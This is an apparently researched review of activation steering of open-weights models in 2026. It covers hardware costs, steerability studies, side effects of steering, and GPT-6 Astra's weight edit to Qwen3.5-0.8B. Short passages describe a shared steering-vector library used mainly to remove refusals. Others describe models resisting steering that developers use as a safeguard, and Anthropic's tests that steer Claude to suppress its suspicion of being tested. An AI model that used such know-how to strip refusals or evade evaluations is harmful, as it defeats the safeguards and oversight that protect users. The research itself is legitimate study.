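Desai and colleagues report that their system is up to 41 times faster than an older tool for reading activations and uses up to seven times less memory. The older tool reran the model for each layer and managed only 0.6 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 8B, while the new system managed 20 to 25. This is a large improvement for people who want to inspect a model, but it does not show how much steering slows ordinary use, because the researchers did not compare their system with the same model running without hooks. They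 say steering causes no loss of speed, which is plausible given how little arithmetic it adds, but they give no measurement.

The paper also contains errors that make its exact figures hard to trust. It reports speeds of 20 to 100 tokens a second, but its tables show about 17 to 28. One table's caption still includes a note to replace dummy values with measured results. Another table reports steering at layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. The paper is reasonable evidence that a 70B model can be steered across four processors, but only weak evidence of how well this works.

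### Buying or renting the hardware

A person who wants to steer V4-Flash can buy a machine with at least 96 GB of memory or rent one by the hour. Buying becomes cheaper after

hours of use = purchase price ÷ (hourly rent − hourly cost of electricity)

With made-up prices of $5,000 to buy the hardware and $2 an hour to rent, and negligible electricity costs, buying breaks even after 2,500 hours of use, or a little over a year of 40-hour weeks. Renting makes more sense for someone who wants to try a few steering vectors, while an engineer who would use the model as a daily coding assistant might prefer to buy.

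Electricity is cheap by comparison. Antirez measured a peak of 50 watts on his M3 Max while it generated text at full speed. At 27 tokens a second, a kilowatt-hour is enough for about 1.9 million tokens.

Rented hardware costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so a single user pays far more per token than a customer of a shared API. A machine running at 25 tokens a second produces 90,000 tokens an hour, so at the same made-up rent of $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $22. A company can reduce the cost per token by sharing a machine among its staff. DwarfStar's developers got a combined 120 tokens a second from a server with eight NVIDIA L40S processors, although that server would also cost more than a single workstation.

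Makarov's experiments show how hardware limits research. Makarov ran them on one graphics card with 8 GB of memory and chose models of about 2 billion weights because they fit. A model of 8 billion weights would have taken up only 4 GB at 4 bits, but the experiments compared quantized models with full-precision ones, and at 16 bits the same model would have needed 16 GB.

Even with more memory, V4-Flash would have been too slow to be a practical replacement. For each model, Makarov tested 353 steering configurations on 3,000 prompts, with answers of up to 50 tokens, for a total of up to 53 million tokens. The card generated these in about two days by processing 32 prompts at a time. V4-Flash, processing one prompt at a time at 25 tokens a second, would have taken more than three weeks.

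## What steering has achieved on stronger open-weights models

Goedecke assumes that a stronger model is more worth steering because it can do more once steered. A model's strength may also affect how well steering works, and researchers have found signs of two opposing effects. A more capable model may be easier to steer because it represents concepts more cleanly, or harder because it is better at detecting and correcting mistakes in its answer.

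### Whether stronger models are easier to steer

A study published in the journal *Science* in early 2026 found that newer and larger models were more steerable than older and smaller ones. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, by McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, seems to conflict with this. They used unrelated SAE features to steer models away from the task, then looked for answers in which the model returned to it while the steering was still on. Llama 3.3 70B recovered in 3.8% of cases, and the smaller models in less than 1%.

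McKenzie and colleagues linked the recoveries to 26 of Llama's SAE features. Ablating those features cut the recovery rate by 25%, so most of the ability must lie elsewhere in the model. Prompts about the model's own way of answering made recoveries four times as common. If both changes are relative to the 3.8% rate, ablation lowers it to about 2.9% and prompting raises it to about 15%.

The two results are compatible, because steerability measures how far a vector can move a model's behaviour, while McKenzie and colleagues counted how often the model moved back. Llama failed to recover in more than 96% of cases, so it could easily be both more steerable than a small model and more likely to recover. Recovery may also depend on what the steering does. A model that drifts into baseball while answering a tax question has an obvious mistake to correct, but a model steered towards short answers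 is still answering the question. Models should therefore recover less often from steering for style, though this is an inference. One 70B model also doesn't prove that size causes the higher recovery rate, since it differs from the smaller models in other ways.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance to steering could protect a model from someone who tries to steer it to cause harm, but it could also defeat steering that developers use as a safeguard.

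### A forecast that steering will stop working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that stronger models will have a narrower range of useful steering strengths, based partly on a small test of Google's Gemma 3 models. The steering vector was the difference between a model's activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. The test steered each model while asking what type of bird a caracara is, and separately measured how much steering at the same strengths hurt its answers to five simple Python questions.

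Over a range of steering strengths, the smaller models called the caracara an owl but could still program. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The three smallest models showed the same pattern on two more questions, one about geography and one about planets.

This evidence is thin because it covers only three facts, five coding questions and one family of models. Commenters objected that the test used the simplest kind of steering. One suggested that adding a vector may push a large model's activations outside the region they normally occupy, which a better method could avoid. Another recommended steering more layers, and reported that a different method that works on the weights had shown no clear limit on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion weights.

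The post's author agreed that better methods might keep up, but replied that anyone relying on steering would then have to keep finding them. The author also suspected that false facts are unusually hard to steer towards, because larger models store facts more redundantly across their layers. If so, the test is weak evidence about steering for brevity or tone. It would still matter for safety tests like Anthropic's, which try to stop a model from correctly believing that it is being tested. On Claude Opus 4.6, steering had little effect on the model's unvoiced suspicion, which fits the forecast, though other explanations fit too.

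### Steering Llama 3.3 70B to ask questions

*From Behavior to Mechanism* found a wide range of useful steering strengths on a fairly large model. Most of the paper compares how six models respond to pressure from prompts. Its prompts include 100 requests that conflict mildly with a model's values, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Without added pressure, Llama 3.3 70B answered 58 of these and asked a clarifying question about the other 42.

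The experiment looked for a direction that could explain that split. It computed a difference-of-means vector from 50 of the prompts, comparing those that led to a question with those that did not. It then added the vector at every token, at layer 40 of 80, while the model answered the other 50 prompts.

| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that asked a question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

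The rate ranged from 0% with the strongest push away from the behaviour to 86% with the strongest push towards it, and the unsteered rate was near the middle. The residual stream at that layer had a typical length of 12.1, about the same as the strongest push. Even at that strength, the text stayed fluent and on topic. But the experiment included no capability tests of the steered model, so steering could have done damage that the text didn't show.

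Removing the direction took more work than adding it, because later layers can restore it after it is removed from an earlier one. The experiment therefore removed it at all 80 layers. The model then asked questions on 9 of the 50 prompts, down from 21. When the half of the prompts used to find the direction swapped roles with the half used to test it, the count fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left the counts at 19 and 23. The directions found from the two halves had a similarity of 0.82, so it is unlikely that either was an accident of the prompts used to find it.

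Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question on 60 of the same 100 prompts, more often than Llama did. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether a similar direction causes it to ask these questions. The paper could test a cause of Llama's behavior but could only describe the behavior of the closed models.

### What steering costs the model

Two evaluations from the autumn of 2026 measured how much ability a model loses as steering gets stronger. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) looked for the strongest steering effect that kept this loss within a preset limit. Raj tested four open-weights models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Raj steered each behaviour up and down in every model, for a total of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

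For each combination, Raj tried several strengths and measured the change in accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, of knowledge, science and common sense. A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that change stayed within the allowed loss on all three tests. For example, a drop of 0.5 points on one test, with an interval from −1.8 to +0.8, would fail a one-point limit but pass a three-point one. Raj then tested the best acceptable strength, unchanged, on new questions.

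| Allowed loss | Combinations where some steering was acceptable | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 chosen strengths still changed behaviour on new questions, but only 9 also kept the loss within one point. Raj accepts that some of those failures may be noise, since a strict confidence bound can reject a harmless setting. On average, steering shifted the probability of the targeted answer by about 12 percentage points, a moderate effect.

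Staying within the limit on three tests did not protect other abilities. At the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10 points. That test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average, and by more at higher steering strengths.

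Steering also works better when a model chooses between two answers than when it writes freely. When the models wrote their own answers, steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering for more refusal did not produce any. Raj found that steering in either direction increased hallucination (stating made-up things as fact), from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They measured how clearly each answer expressed a chosen concept and averaged eleven kinds of side effect, such as lost mathematical ability and greater social bias. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the concept, and any steering method that expressed the concept more clearly than prompting also had worse side effects.

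Heyman and Vandeputte's method, one of the strongest on AxBench, raised the concept rating by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.30 on the larger. Its side-effect scores were 0.11 and 0.12 respectively, so steering the larger model did not reduce side effects.

The damage from steering can also depend on the language of the prompt. Yang and colleagues made their vectors from English examples and then asked questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference-of-means vectors increased expression of the concept by 0.31, the same as with English prompts. But the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58, and the loss of relevance to the question more than doubled. A company that tests a vector only in English could miss most of the damage.

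Weak steering sometimes improved abilities it was not meant to affect. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering vector, these improvements disappeared or turned into losses. If the improvements had come merely from disturbing the model, the reversed vector should have produced them too. The result suggests instead that the directions for different behaviours overlap.

### One vector for four tasks

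A panel of sliders works only if moving a slider further gives more of the same quality and moving two sliders gives both qualities at once. Both assumptions follow from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space and the concept's intensity as distance along that direction.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built counterexamples to both. He trained a single vector v and four strengths α₁ to α₄ so that adding each αᵢv steered a model towards a different task, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards a third, unrelated task.

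A simplified feed-forward part shows how this is possible. Let a be the amount of the direction in the stream, and suppose a later layer computes

first output = max(0, a) − 2 · max(0, a − 1) + max(0, a − 2)

second output = max(0, a − 1) − 2 · max(0, a − 2) + max(0, a − 3)

At a strength of 1, the first output is 1 and the second is 0. At a strength of 2, these values swap. If the first output makes the model gloomy and the second makes it rhyme, doubling the strength makes the model rhyme instead of being gloomy. Real layers are far more complicated, but they also contain functions that bend like this, and researchers can use training to search for a vector that exploits the bends.

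One objection is that Hewitt trained his vectors to misbehave, whereas people usually calculate theirs from contrasting prompts or take them from an SAE. He replies that averages of activations are odd too, and that nobody has defined a "natural" vector in a way that excludes his. He also says people have a reason to use vectors trained this way, because they steer better than the usual ones.

Hewitt proved that such vectors exist but did not show that ordinary ones behave this way. In the Llama experiment, an ordinary difference-of-means vector did what the hypothesis predicts, producing more questions at every increase in strength. For someone building sliders, the objection still means that a test at one strength is weak evidence about another, and that two vectors which work separately need testing together. Hewitt accepts that steering by addition works well and objects only to relying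 on the hypothesis to explain it.

### GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model

In November 2026, the closed model GPT-6 Astra found a way to steer an open-weights model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to make Qwen better at mathematics without using gradients, the calculation that ordinary training depends on. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

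Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats itself until it reaches the token limit. Of its first 96 test answers, 85 hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* that Astra had a Python environment, practice problems and up to 50 rounds of running the model. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that the feed-forward layers in layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream, and weakened it by editing 131,072 weights.

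Takehi and colleagues presented this as a new way to program neural networks. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit is a special case of activation steering. Astra wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, used them to build a direction for looping, chose where to apply it, and saved the change in the weights. Apart from the last step, this is the usual procedure for making a steering vector. In symbols, the edit amounts to

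y′ = y + (u · x)d

where y is the output of the feed-forward part, d is the fixed direction, x is the current activations, and u determines how hard to push. A LoRA adapter of the simplest kind has the same form. The push is large when the activations contain the pattern that u picks out and close to zero when they don't, which may be why the edit left the model's other abilities intact.

Seeing the edit as steering also helped Wang and colleagues improve it. They kept Astra's direction but trained u, which made the edit more effective. In their tests, Astra's short invented texts also gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own answers did, perhaps because the invented pairs differed in little except repetition, unlike real answers.

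Other critics agreed that the method was less novel than it sounded. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports Goedecke's conclusion that Astra had taken the same steps as a human researcher would. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) objects that the post mixed this experiment, in which Astra wrote Python programs, with others in which it read raw weights without any tools. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, said that Astra could probably do this only because it had been trained on earlier experiments by people. None of these objections casts doubt on the improvement itself.

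| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers that ran out of space | 93% | 33.1% |

The change in the last row accounts for most of the others. Before the edit, only about 7% of the mathematics answers reached an end, so the model could hardly have scored well. Afterwards about 67% did. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which seldom loops, but at best raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7%, IT之家 reports. The edit to Qwen removed an obstacle to an ability it already had.

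This supports Goedecke's doubt that anyone will find a steering vector for intelligence, but it also shows that steering can produce large gains without one. One direction, applied at two layers, multiplied a mathematics score by six. It worked because the model had a single large fault, and stronger models probably have fewer such faults. The models that Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times.

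The experiment also shows how users of closed models can make up for some of what they lose. They can't steer Astra, but they can ask it to do the skilled part of steering an open model, such as writing the contrasting examples and choosing the layers. They still need the open model's weights to apply the result.

### Goedecke's six months

Goedecke wrote in May 2026 that he was not optimistic about steering, but that if it had practical uses, people should find out within six months. He wondered whether programs like DwarfStar would come with a library of features to boost, and whether people would rush to extract such features from each popular open model, as they already rush to make quantized copies.

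By September 2026, according to *Autoresearch*, one project was sharing a library of steering vectors for seven open-weights models from five developers, including DeepSeek. Its main purpose is to remove refusals, the one use that Goedecke had already conceded after readers pointed it out. The library is still far from the panel of sliders he described, which would adjust traits such as brevity or care.

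Others have shared tools for interpreting V4-Flash rather than steering it. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* provides files, fitted on only 25 prompts, that estimate how activations at one layer affect those at a later layer. Someone could use them to look for useful steering directions.

Product uses are harder to find. Anthropic's plan to steer Claude Fable 5 on some requests would have been one, but the company dropped it within 48 hours. Ko suggested that vLLM-Hook could stop a bank's assistant from recommending a rival's products, but didn't report a customer using it that way. Antirez used a steered V4-Flash himself and liked it, but he also wrote the program.

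The Astra edit is the best candidate for a practical use of steering, and it came out just before the six months were up. It made a real model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, much better at two kinds of task and needed no hook once Astra had saved it. But it did not depend on the stronger open models that prompted Goedecke's prediction, since Qwen3.5-0.8B is far weaker than V4-Flash and fits on almost any computer. The new factor was a closed model capable enough to do the research.

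Within six months, people had found two narrow practical uses for steering, which were removing a behaviour that training had put there and repairing a fault. Neither required an open model that could compete with the frontier. Six months was also a short time for people to build a library of steering vectors for V4-Flash, because DeepSeek fine-tuned the model again in July and released a differently built successor in September. Anyone who had collected vectors for the April version would have had to test them all again.

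### Why researchers still use small models

Most of the recent experiments used models that engineers would not choose for serious work. Raj used models with 7 to 8 billion weights, Yang and colleagues used models with 2 and 9 billion, and the model Astra repaired had 0.8 billion. Goodfire's November 2026 research used models about a three-hundredth the size of frontier systems. McKenzie and colleagues and *From Behavior to Mechanism* used models with up to 70 billion weights, but Llama 3.3 70B dates from December 2024 and was not at the frontier even then.

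One reason is that a careful evaluation takes many runs. Raj tested seven behaviours at eight nonzero strengths each, with 4,418 multiple-choice questions per run. With one unsteered run for comparison, that comes to about 250,000 answers per model, not counting the searches for the right layer or the tests on new questions. Even on small Gemma models, Yang and colleagues ran their more compute-intensive tests on only 50 of their 500 concepts, and limited full fine-tuning to 20 to save computing power.

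Small models also make fairer comparisons possible, and each study that uses one gives later studies a reason to use it too. Raj chose four models of similar size so that differences between them would come from design and training rather than scale. Yang and colleagues steered the same layer of the same two Gemma models that other teams had already trained methods for, so they could compare new methods with established ones on equal terms.

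Raj warns that the limits he found may not hold for larger models or for mixture-of-experts models. V4-Flash is a larger mixture-of-experts model, so we can't infer the downsides of steering it from these results.
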